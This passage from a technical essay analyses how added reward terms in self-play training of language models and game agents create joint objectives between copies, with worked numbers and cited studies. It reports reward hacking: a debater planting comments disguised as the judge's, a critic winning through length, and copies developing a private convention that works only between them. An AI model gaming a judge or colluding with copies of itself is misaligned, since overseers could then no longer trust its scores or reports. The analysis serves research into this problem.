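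Competition did make the judge harder to fool. When Alice trained alone on the judge's verdicts, she learned tricks such as writing comments disguised as the judge's own. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and her accuracy fell. With Bob as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held up as training continued. The peak was 72.6% for Alice alone and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

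Bob was able to exploit the judge even though the two rewards always added up to 1. In early experiments without a word limit, his criticisms grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance. The program enforces them by subtracting a penalty from Bob's reward when he exceeds them, and it replaces either player's reward with −1 if the private reasoning is in the wrong format. The judge's verdict still divides exactly 1 point between the players, but these adjustments mean that the rewards that train the network can add up to less.

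## Training terms besides the game outcome

Programmers rarely train a network on the result of the game alone. Kenton and colleagues' debaters, for example, lose reward for exceeding a word limit or breaking a format. Other programmers reward a network for varying its moves, for staying close to an earlier model or for making progress before the game ends.

Let B1 be everything the program adds to seat 1's return, and B2 everything it adds to seat 2's. In a constant-sum game, the joint return is then

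E[R1 + B1 + R2 + B2] = c + E[B1 + B2]

The game rewards sum to a constant c, which has zero gradient, so the joint gradient is ∇E[B1 + B2], where B1 and B2 are the added terms. The copies' joint objective is therefore whatever these terms reward, and it depends on winning only if the terms do.

A joint objective doesn't have to involve cooperation. If each seat's term depends only on that seat's moves, the own-seat update contains the whole joint gradient. Both copies can then improve their own terms, but neither can affect the other's. Training can reward behaviour that helps both copies when a single move raises both terms.

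### A format bonus of 0.1

Suppose two copies play a game scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and each also earns 0.1 if it writes its moves in the required format. If both do, the winner gets 1.1 and the loser −0.9, for a total of 0.2. The total is 0.1 if only one does and 0 if neither does.

If each copy follows the format with probability f, the joint return is 0.2f. Raising f from 0.6 to 1 raises the joint return from 0.12 to 0.20, regardless of which seat wins more often. The gradient of the joint return with respect to f is 0.2, and each seat's own output contributes 0.1 of it.

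If the program adds the bonus on every turn, both copies gain from longer games, just as a penalty per move makes both gain from shorter ones. Ten extra turns add as much to a copy's reward as winning instead of drawing.

### What the common terms reward

Four kinds of added term are common. In the table, H_k is the entropy of the network's move probabilities on turn k, which measures how varied its choice is. It is 0 when one move is certain and log n when n moves are equally likely. p_k is the probability the network gives to the move it chose, and q_k is the probability a fixed reference model gives to the same move. F is 1 for a correct format and 0 otherwise, L is the length of the seat's text, and Φ_k is a score for the seat's progress before move k.

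| Term | Addition to one seat's return | What both copies gain from |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | α Σ H_k over its turns | Varied moves and more turns |
| KL penalty | −β Σ log(p_k/q_k) over its turns | Playing like the reference model |
| Format or length reward | 0.1F or −λL | Correct format or short text |
| Progress reward | Σ (Φ_k+1 − Φ_k) over all moves | Endings where both have progressed |

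In rock-paper-scissors, an entropy bonus makes the joint return 2αH, where α is the bonus's weight and H is the entropy of the shared policy. With α = 0.1, the joint return is 0.206 when the copies play the three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 0.220 when they play each with equal probability. Equal probabilities are also the equilibrium of this game. In a game whose equilibrium is uneven, the bonus would pull both copies away from it.

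The KL penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the network has moved from the reference model. The divergence is the average of log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the network and the reference model give to a move. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, point out that if the reference model chooses evenly among all moves, a KL penalty acts like an entropy bonus, up to a constant. The constant matters when games vary in length. With n legal moves, the reward per turn is log n higher with an entropy bonus than with the matching penalty, before multiplying by the weight. The bonus therefore favours long games, while the penalty can favour short ones.

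A KL penalty can also reward two copies for going easy on each other, if the reference model does. Suppose a critic in a debate starts from a model that concedes 20% of the time. If it learns never to concede, its divergence from that model is log(1/0.8), or about 0.22. With β = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.002 points per debate. If the reference model conceded 99% of the time, the penalty would be about 0.05. Both are small in a debate worth one point, but they could determine what the network does when conceding doesn't affect the verdict.

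A progress reward, the change in a score Φ after each move, adds up over a game to the final Φ minus the starting Φ. If Φ counts captured pieces, even exchanges again benefit both players. A designer can avoid this by setting Φ to zero at the end of every game. Each seat's total is then minus its starting Φ, whatever the players do, so the reward creates no joint objective. If the program credits each move only with later rewards, Φ acts as a baseline.

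### Terms in the return and terms in the loss

A programmer can put the same entropy or KL term in either of two places. If the term is part of the return, earlier moves get credit for leading to positions where it is high. If it is part of the loss, the quantity that the program differentiates directly, it changes only the move probabilities in the positions that the game happened to reach. Let b_k be the value of such a term on turn k. The gradient of its expected total has two parts:

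∇E[Σ b_k] = E[Σ ∇b_k] + E[Σ b_k · (sum of ∇ log π_θ over the moves before turn k)]

A loss term provides only the first part. The second part can reward two copies for steering the game together, although for each seat, the own-seat update counts only that seat's earlier moves.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call an entropy term in the loss an entropy cost and one in the return an entropy reward. They tested both on single agents, including one that moved along a chain of five positions and lost 0.05 on every step until it reached the end. At the start of training, the entropy reward added about 0.14 per step, so the agent gained a net 0.09 for each step it stayed in the game. It hardly learned to reach the end when the entropy reward had a fixed weight, but it did learn with only an entropy cost.

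Similarly, a simulated two-legged robot trained to walk forward with the entropy reward learned to do the splits and stay in place, because longer episodes brought more reward. In self-play, an entropy reward could also reward both copies for prolonging a game. An entropy cost would still push both towards varied moves without rewarding extra turns, and their returns would still add up to c.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that language-model training often includes the KL penalty in the reward. The original description of GRPO puts it in the loss instead. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that a loss applied to each token (a word or piece of a word) gives at best part of the KL gradient, because it ignores how each token affects the divergence at later tokens.

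They also found that a common way of implementing the penalty has no effect on average. If a program differentiates log(p/q) directly, q drops out because it doesn't depend on θ. This leaves ∇ log p, the score, whose expected value is zero. In a small test, the divergence grew under this loss, which was supposed to reduce it. A system described as using a "KL penalty" may therefore not pull the copies towards the reference model during training.

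### Making the terms cancel

A designer can keep the added terms and restore the constant sum by giving each seat its own term minus the other's:

seat 1: R1 + B1 − B2
seat 2: R2 + B2 − B1

The additions cancel, so the joint return is c again. With the format bonus of 0.1, the rewards after a win for seat 1 change as follows:

| Who keeps to the format | Ordinary bonus | Sum | Bonus minus the other's | Sum |
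|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.1 and −0.9 | 0.2 | 1 and −1 | 0 |
| Seat 1 only | 1.1 and −1 | 0.1 | 1.1 and −1.1 | 0 |
| Seat 2 only | 1 and −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 and −0.9 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 and −1 | 0 |

Each copy still earns 0.1 more by following the format, so the network still learns to follow it. The subtraction removes the joint gradient. If neither copy can influence the other's format, it doesn't change the own-seat update, because the subtracted bonus is a nonstrategic payoff like the −6q in the prisoner's dilemma.

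Subtracting the opponent's term changes behaviour when one seat's moves affect the other's term. With a bonus on every turn, players no longer gain by prolonging the game, because they alternate turns and their bonus totals differ by at most 0.1. But each copy now gains by making its opponent break the format, perhaps by sending it confusing text. OpenAI Five uses a similar subtraction between its two teams.

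Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, apply the same idea to a KL penalty. If seat 1 chooses a move with probability p₁ and the reference policy gives that move probability q₁, and likewise for seat 2, the rewards are

seat 1: R1 − η log(p₁/q₁) + η log(p₂/q₂)
seat 2: R2 − η log(p₂/q₂) + η log(p₁/q₁)

For example, suppose both copies play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reference policy plays each with probability 1/3, and η is 0.2. If seat 1's rock beats seat 2's scissors, seat 1's reward of 1 falls by 0.081 because it plays rock more often than the reference policy does. It falls by another 0.102 because seat 2 plays scissors less often than the reference policy does. Seat 2's reward rises by the same total, from −1 to about −0.817, so the two rewards still add up to zero. In games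 with turns, the penalty is subtracted from the reward of the player who moves and added to the other player's.

Perolat and colleagues introduced these terms to stop strategies from cycling during learning. They prove that, under a standard learning rule, strategies in a zero-sum game keep returning close to where they started if the equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. The added terms make the strategies converge, but to a slightly different equilibrium. Repeatedly solving the regularised game, using each solution as the next reference policy, leads to the original equilibrium. DeepMind's DeepNash (2022), which learned the board game Stratego by self-play, uses a regularised reward of this form, in which the two players' log-ratio terms have opposite signs.

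Perolat and colleagues also give a reward that penalises only the player to move and divides the penalty by the probability that the other player's moves and chance lead to the position. The players' rewards don't have a constant sum, so the copies have a joint objective of staying close to the reference policy. But the division cancels the other player's influence on how often the position occurs. Each copy's average penalty then depends only on its own policy, so neither copy can reduce the other's.

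### A quality score that both roles share

Subtraction removes any term that both seats receive equally, so it can't repair one. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a term. One language model writes instructions as the challenger and answers them as the solver. In the first version, the solver earned a reward R for its answer, and the challenger earned −R, averaged over several answers. Some runs degenerated. With one reward model, for example, the solver began answering most instructions in Python code, whether or not that helped.

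Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score, Q, to both players' rewards and noted that the game was no longer zero-sum. A frozen copy of the original model gives up to seven points for qualities such as a clear instruction and a useful answer. The joint return is then 2E[Q], so both copies are rewarded for clear instructions that the solver can answer well. A format bonus doesn't reward the challenger for helping the solver.

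With the score, training could continue more or less indefinitely, but the gain on the final test was small. The model beat its starting version in 40.6% of comparisons when trained with the score and 40.1% when trained without it. A starting model compared with itself would win a third of comparisons and tie another third.

The KL penalty in the loss printed by Kuba and colleagues has the form that Tang and Munos warn about. If a program differentiated the penalty exactly as written, its gradient would average to zero. But Kuba and colleagues describe the penalty as pivotal in keeping the challenger from writing nonsense, so their code may compute it differently.

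### An attacker and a defender

Self-play can also train a model to resist harmful requests. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one model plays both an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites a given harmful or harmless request to mislead the defender, which then answers. A separate judge model decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the defender refused.

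| Term | Attacker | Defender | Do they cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | Gains if the answer is harmful | Loses the same amount | Yes |
| Refusal | Gains if the defender refuses a harmless request or accepts a harmful one | Loses the same amount | Yes |
| Format | Gains or loses by its own format | Gains or loses by its own format | No |
| Faithful rewriting | Gains if the request stays harmful or harmless, loses if not | None | No |
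| KL penalty | Pays for its own text | Pays for its own text | No |

If each of the first four terms is worth 1 point, the rewards before the KL penalty add up to 3 whenever both players use the right format and the attacker rewrites faithfully, whether or not the attack succeeds. The copies' joint objective is therefore correct format, faithful rewriting and text close to the original model's. This objective doesn't directly reward deliberately weak attacks, which would lose the attacker points on the first two terms. The rewriting bonus might still weaken some attacks, because a request that the judge still recognises as harmful is probably easier for the defender to recognise too.

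In this system, each token's return includes a KL penalty, but only for the divergence of later tokens in the same player's text. The attacker's request also affects how far the defender's answer departs from the original model. The joint gradient includes that effect, but the training update omits it, so the attacker isn't trained to write requests that keep the defender's penalty low.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the format and rewriting terms would break the zero-sum structure if they counted as payoffs. They instead treat the terms as constraints on which policies the players may use, and the bonuses as a soft way of enforcing those constraints. This treatment helps to justify their theorem that the defender is safe at equilibrium, which assumes a zero-sum game. But it doesn't make the joint gradient zero during training, when the network still breaks the constraints.

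Half of the requests go straight to the defender. No opponent's return offsets the defender's in these games, so a good answer raises the joint return, but only one copy plays, so it has no other copy to help. The program also normalises the two roles' rewards separately, which can weight them unequally and add a joint term like the one that seat weights produce.

The last addition is unrelated to the game and appears only in the loss. To preserve the model's conversational ability, the program can train it to imitate 30,000 filtered answers of the kind the original model gives. This affects the attacker as well, because both roles share the same parameters. For a 14-billion-parameter model, self-play without this term reduced the success rate of one set of attacks from 74.2% to 27.2%, but the model's win rate on a test of general instruction-following fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. With the term,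 the win rate recovered to 38.1%, but attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time.

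## What training experiments and working systems show

The proofs establish what the joint gradient is, but not how much it affects a large network learning from noisy games. One way to measure this is to keep the game fixed and vary only how strongly the players' rewards conflict.

### One negotiation game, three objectives

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, studied self-play using a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls), and each knows only what the items are worth to itself. They exchange messages, and then each privately writes down the items it claims. If the two claims together make up exactly the full collection, each player scores the value of its own items, up to 10 points. Otherwise both score zero.

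Let X and Y be the two players' scores. Player 1's reward is X + λY and player 2's is Y + λX, where λ sets how much each player cares about the other's score. The game is cooperative at λ = 1, semi-competitive at λ = 0 and strictly competitive at λ = −1. The sum and difference of the rewards are

R1 + R2 = (1 + λ)(X + Y)

R1 − R2 = (1 − λ)(X − Y)

In an ordinary self-play update, λ would therefore set the balance between half the joint gradient, which depends on the sum, and the competitive part, which depends on the difference. The competitive part is zero at λ = 1, and the joint gradient is zero at λ = −1.

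Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, with a simpler method than the policy gradient. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games. The program kept a player's record of a game if that player's reward was above average, and then trained the model to imitate those records.

| | Semi-competitive | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per player | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
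| Both players' item scores together, X + Y | 0.8 → 11.6 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Games ending in agreement | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Games where neither could gain without the other losing | 2.2% → 46.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |

The rewards in the first row are on different scales because a cooperative player's reward includes both scores. On the common scale of X + Y, players rewarded only for their own items averaged 11.6 out of a possible 15, nearly matching the cooperative players' 12.1.

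Both players get nothing if a negotiation fails, so each player's own reward already favours reaching a deal. The choice of objective affected the quality of the deals. The cooperative model found an efficient division in 89.6% of games, about twice as often as the semi-competitive model. Its conversations also grew longer, and its copies often shared their exact valuations with each other.

Both models also improved when they played with people, from 0.8 to 4.9 points in the semi-competitive game and from 4.6 to 11.6 in the cooperative one. Liao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to completing more games, not to better bargaining. The correlation between training rounds and score was 0.29 across all semi-competitive games with people, but −0.04 across those that ended in agreement.

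This early result comes from one game and a model that is now several generations old, but it shows that self-play can greatly increase a joint return when the rewards allow it.

### A zero-sum game with a training signal that isn't

In the strictly competitive game, the average reward is always zero, so Liao and colleagues tracked how often copies of the model reached agreement and how well the model played against GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model. The copies reached agreement more often over time, but the model did not improve against GPT-4. About 95% of the model's preliminary games with people ended without an agreement.

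The copies had learned to claim the items that the *other* player should receive. Suppose they agree that player 1 gets three books and player 2 gets two hats and a ball. Player 1 then claims the hats and the ball, and player 2 claims the books. The claims add up to the whole collection, so the deal goes through with the shares swapped. A person playing as player 2 would also claim the hats and the ball, so the two claims would conflict.

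Two copies had therefore developed a convention that worked only between them, in a zero-sum game. The program trained the model to imitate some records and ignored the rest, which is equivalent to giving each kept record a return of 1 and each discarded record a return of 0. Because the model was trained on these returns rather than the game's rewards, the convention is not a counterexample to the claim that constant-sum self-play has no joint objective.

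Few games had a winner at first, so Liao and colleagues also kept records from games that ended in agreement with both rewards at zero. The number of records that the program kept then depended on how the game ended:

| Outcome | Rewards | Records kept |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Agreement, one player does better | for example, +3 and −3 | 1 |
| Agreement, both do equally well | 0 and 0 | 2 |

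The third column is the sum of the two returns that training used. This sum isn't constant, and the copies could raise it by agreeing more often. In the real game, a player facing a loss of 3 would do better to refuse the deal and get 0. The filter discarded that player's record whether the player accepted or refused, so training gave no direct reason to refuse.

Liao and colleagues instead attribute the swapped claims to the small number of early games that ended in agreement. The model had little to imitate, and some of those games happened to use the swapped form. Both explanations could be true, since the filter rewarded any kind of agreement and the small sample could have determined which kind spread.

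The same problem would arise in chess if a program imitated only the winners of its self-play games. It would keep the winner's record from each decisive game and nothing from a draw, so both copies would gain by avoiding draws. Subtracting a baseline from the two returns or multiplying them by the same number keeps their sum constant, but discarding returns below a cut-off generally doesn't.

### Training with and without the cross-seat terms

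Another way to test the theory is to change the update but not the rewards. Aghajohari and colleagues trained agents against an opponent that plays its best response to them. They also added the update that raises one copy's return through the moves of both copies, then repeated the training without it.

In their six-round prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 point in a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Agents trained with the extra update learned tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying their opponent's last move. Agents trained without it defected in the first round and then also copied their opponent's last move.

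The opening move determines how well two copies do together. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in all six rounds and lose 6 points each, but if both defect first and then copy each other, they defect in every round and lose 12 points each.

An agent would learn to open this way because of the opponent it trains against. An opponent that plays its best response will often tolerate a first defection if cooperating afterwards is still in its interest, so the agent gains from defecting first. A copy of the agent doesn't tolerate a first defection, but without the extra update the agent never trains against a copy.

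The second test was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a three-by-three grid collecting coins. Each coin belongs to one player, and taking the other player's coin counts as defection. With the extra update, agents averaged 0.33 against copies of themselves, close to the 0.34 that two players get when both always cooperate. Without it, agents did not cooperate with their copies and exploited opponents that always cooperated.

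Agents trained with the extra update retaliated against an opponent that took every coin it could, so they averaged −0.11 against it, compared with −0.31 for an unconditional cooperator.

The Coin Game comparison is less controlled than the prisoner's dilemma comparison because its two versions also used different learning rates and trained against different numbers of past agents. It also had only three runs of each version, compared with ten in the prisoner's dilemma.

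These games differ from zero-sum games, where the same update would do nothing on average. In one round of this prisoner's dilemma, two copies that cooperate with probability p each have an expected return of −2 + p. Cooperating lowers a player's own return by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2, so the gradient through both copies is −1 + 2 = 1, and the update favours cooperation.

If each player's reward is instead its own points minus the other's, and the players cooperate with probabilities a and b, player 1's expected return is 3(b − a), which is zero whenever a = b. The gradient through both copies is therefore −3 + 3 = 0. Aghajohari and colleagues tested only games with a varying sum, so their evidence for the constant-sum case is a proof rather than an experiment.

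### Learning while the total stays at zero

Liu and colleagues trained language models on tic-tac-toe, poker and negotiation in a setup close to the case in the proof. The program computes the second player's return as the negative of the first's and gives both KL terms zero weight.

The two seats' shares of the wins show how little the results of self-play reveal about progress:

| Training step | First player's wins | Second player's wins | Wins against Gemini 2.0 Flash |
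|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.7% | 57.3% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 48.7% | 51.3% | 28.5% |
| 256 | 53.2% | 46.8% | 51.8% |
| 400 | 62.4% | 37.6% | 67.4% |

The first two columns always add up to 100%, while the model gets much better against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that does not change during training. The figures in the last column probably come from few matches, since many results for individual games are multiples of one sixteenth. In a separate evaluation in the same paper, the rise on the three training games was smaller, from 18.2% to 47.1%.

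Liu and colleagues also matched the model against its version from 16 steps earlier. It won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. The own-seat update should produce a small advantage over the earlier version, but margins this small could be due to chance unless they come from thousands of games.

The training also improved the models' scores on reasoning tests. Liu and colleagues compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitated 25,000 winning game records from a larger model. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

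| Model | Before training | Imitating expert games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

All five models scored higher with self-play. The gain was large for three and under 2.1 points for the two that had already had more training of other kinds. Across three random seeds, the smallest model averaged 44.5 ± 0.5, so its gain doesn't come from one lucky run.

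A learner's return can keep rising against a fixed opponent, but not in self-play. When Liu and colleagues trained the smallest model on poker against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its average on the reasoning tests ended at 33.4, slightly below where it started. Self-play on the same poker game raised the average to 43.4. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model learned to exploit one opponent's habits, whereas in self-play the opponent kept changing.

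Li and colleagues extended this approach to many more games. Their system started from the same three and used a language model to write 26 new ones, such as a board game won by capturing stones and a poker game in which the hand with the higher median card wins. Changes to the rules, the board size and the way the game appears in text brought the total to 336 variants.

Their training had two stages. In the first, called distillation, the model imitated a larger model's games against itself. Only the second stage was self-play by the model being trained. The scores are averages over 13 benchmarks:

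| Model | Before training | After distillation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

For the smallest model, distillation accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained and self-play for 2.4. The distillation gain is weak evidence about constant-sum rewards, because the model learns by imitation and the update doesn't use the returns. The self-play gains are uncertain, since the comparison appears to use each run's best checkpoint, which tends to exaggerate small improvements.

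Both projects show that a network can keep learning even when its joint return can barely change. Neither isolates the joint gradient, because neither compares a constant sum with a varying one while keeping everything else the same. They also don't test how the trained models treat copies of themselves. A direct experiment would start two runs from the same model, add a small shared bonus to one run, and then have each trained model play a prisoner's dilemma with its own copy.

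### Missing baselines and collapsed reasoning

Liu and colleagues found that their training failed without a separate baseline for each game and seat. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, leaving little more than its move. Its average score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%. With the baselines, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the test scores rose.

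During the collapse, the size of the own-seat gradient jumped erratically and then fell to nearly zero. This gradient is distinct from the joint gradient, which is zero in the successful run too. A model that gives the same short answer almost every time has a score (the gradient of its log-probability) close to zero, so the own-seat update hardly changes the model, whatever return it receives.

The two seats' baselines add up to zero. Both start at zero, and after each game the program moves each one 5% of the way towards that seat's return. Since the returns are opposites, the baselines are too. If seat 1 has a baseline of 0.30 and wins, its baseline rises to 0.335 and the program weights its moves by 1 − 0.335 = 0.665. Seat 2's baseline falls from −0.30 to −0.335, and its moves get a weight of −0.665.

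The baseline in this example includes the result of the game it is used to score. Including that result normally risks biasing the update, but here it only shrinks every weight by 5%, so 0.70 becomes 0.665.

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy gradients, but this may be only part of the explanation. When the first player wins 62.4% of games, its average return is about 0.25, and subtracting that reduces the average squared weight by only 6%. If one seat won 90% of the time, the reduction would be 64%. Clipping and reusing the same games may also have contributed, because a constant added to the returns then no longer averages out exactly.

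### How OpenAI Five kept two teams from sharing a gain

Chess programs can learn from wins and losses alone, but longer games often need more frequent rewards. One example is Dota 2, in which two teams of five characters fight over a map for about 45 minutes. In its account of OpenAI Five, OpenAI (2018) reports that in a simpler one-against-one version, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly than one with additional rewards, and reached a lower level of skill.

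OpenAI therefore rewarded each hero for things that human players also track, such as wealth, kills and last hits (killing blows on computer-controlled units, which earn the hero gold). These rewards are not constant-sum because both teams can collect gold at the same time. Two copies of the system could therefore both do well by leaving each other alone.

To prevent this, OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's reward. The stated purpose was to stop the agents from "finding positive-sum situations". For example, suppose that the heroes earn the following rewards over a short stretch of play:

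| | Team A's heroes | Team B's heroes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before subtraction | 3, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 7 |
| After subtraction | 2.6, 0.6, 0.6, −0.4, −0.4 | 1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |

Each hero loses the other team's average reward, which is 0.4 for heroes on team A and 1 for heroes on team B. Team A's rewards now add up to 3 and team B's to −3.

The two teams' rewards always sum to zero because each team loses five times the other team's average, which equals the total the other team earned. If every hero on both teams earned 1 point by peacefully collecting gold, all ten would end up with 0. A hero could then gain by interrupting the other team, because each point an opponent fails to earn adds 0.2 to the reward of every hero on the interrupting hero's team.

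The method depends on the teams being the same size. If three players with an average of 1 faced five players with an average of 0, the first team would keep its 3 points and the second would get −5, for a total of −2. Weighting the subtraction by team size would fix this.

OpenAI wanted heroes on the same team to cooperate, so it used a setting called team spirit to control how much each hero's reward depended on the team's average instead of its own results. OpenAI raised this setting from 0 to 1 during training. At 1, every hero on team A in the example would receive 0.6 and every hero on team B −0.6. Team spirit changes how a team divides its reward but not the team's total, so the sum over all ten heroes is still zero.

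The subtraction also keeps the total reward at zero when the original rewards contain mistakes. OpenAI found a bug that gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25. If a hero lost 10 points this way before the subtraction, its team's average would fall by 2 and each of the five opponents would gain 2. The total would still be zero, even though heroes would be learning to avoid something useful.

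One fifth of the training games were against past versions of the system. The rewards in those games still sum to zero, but the older side doesn't learn, so the current network can raise its own return by beating it. Those games can't reward two current teams for helping each other, because only one of the teams playing is current.

The system won two of its first three games against an amateur team, and did the same against a semi-professional team. OpenAI doesn't describe a run without the subtraction, so its account shows that the designers took shared gains seriously, but it doesn't show how much the agents would have exploited them.

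### Fixed reward code and its limits

In a two-player game, a program can guarantee a zero sum more simply by setting one player's return to the negative of the other's, as Liu and colleagues do.

Li and colleagues needed more safeguards because a language model wrote their games. The model supplied only functions that determine things such as which moves are legal and who has won. A fixed template, which the model couldn't edit, turned the results into rewards. The system then tested each game with random moves on 60 seeds and illegal moves on another 20, checking that the rewards added up to zero.

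To find out whether the checks worked, Li and colleagues planted 30 defects in the three original games. Six of the defects made the rewards stop adding up to zero, and the zero-sum test caught all six. All 69 newly generated game families that the system put through this test passed, which suggests the template was already preventing most such errors.

Three more of the planted defects swapped the winner and the loser. The rewards still added up to zero, so this test didn't detect them. The system found them only by having a second language model write the same game independently from its description and comparing the results. A constant sum rules out a shared gain but doesn't ensure that the players are learning the intended game.

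Random play can also miss rare failures. If the rewards failed to cancel in 1% of random games, a test of 60 games would miss the problem about 55% of the time. Trained players may reach positions that random players almost never reach, so it would be safer to keep checking the sum during training.

A check that rewards sum to zero should use the final returns, after the program has made all its adjustments. In Li and colleagues' training, the program adds −1.5 to a seat's return for a response longer than 15,360 tokens. If the winner of a game writes one such response, the winner's return falls from 1 to −0.5 while the loser's stays at −1. The returns then total −1.5, even though the game's own rewards sum to zero.

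If one game in 50 contained a single overlong response, the joint return would average −0.03. Like the format bonus, this penalty gives both copies something to improve but little incentive to help each other.
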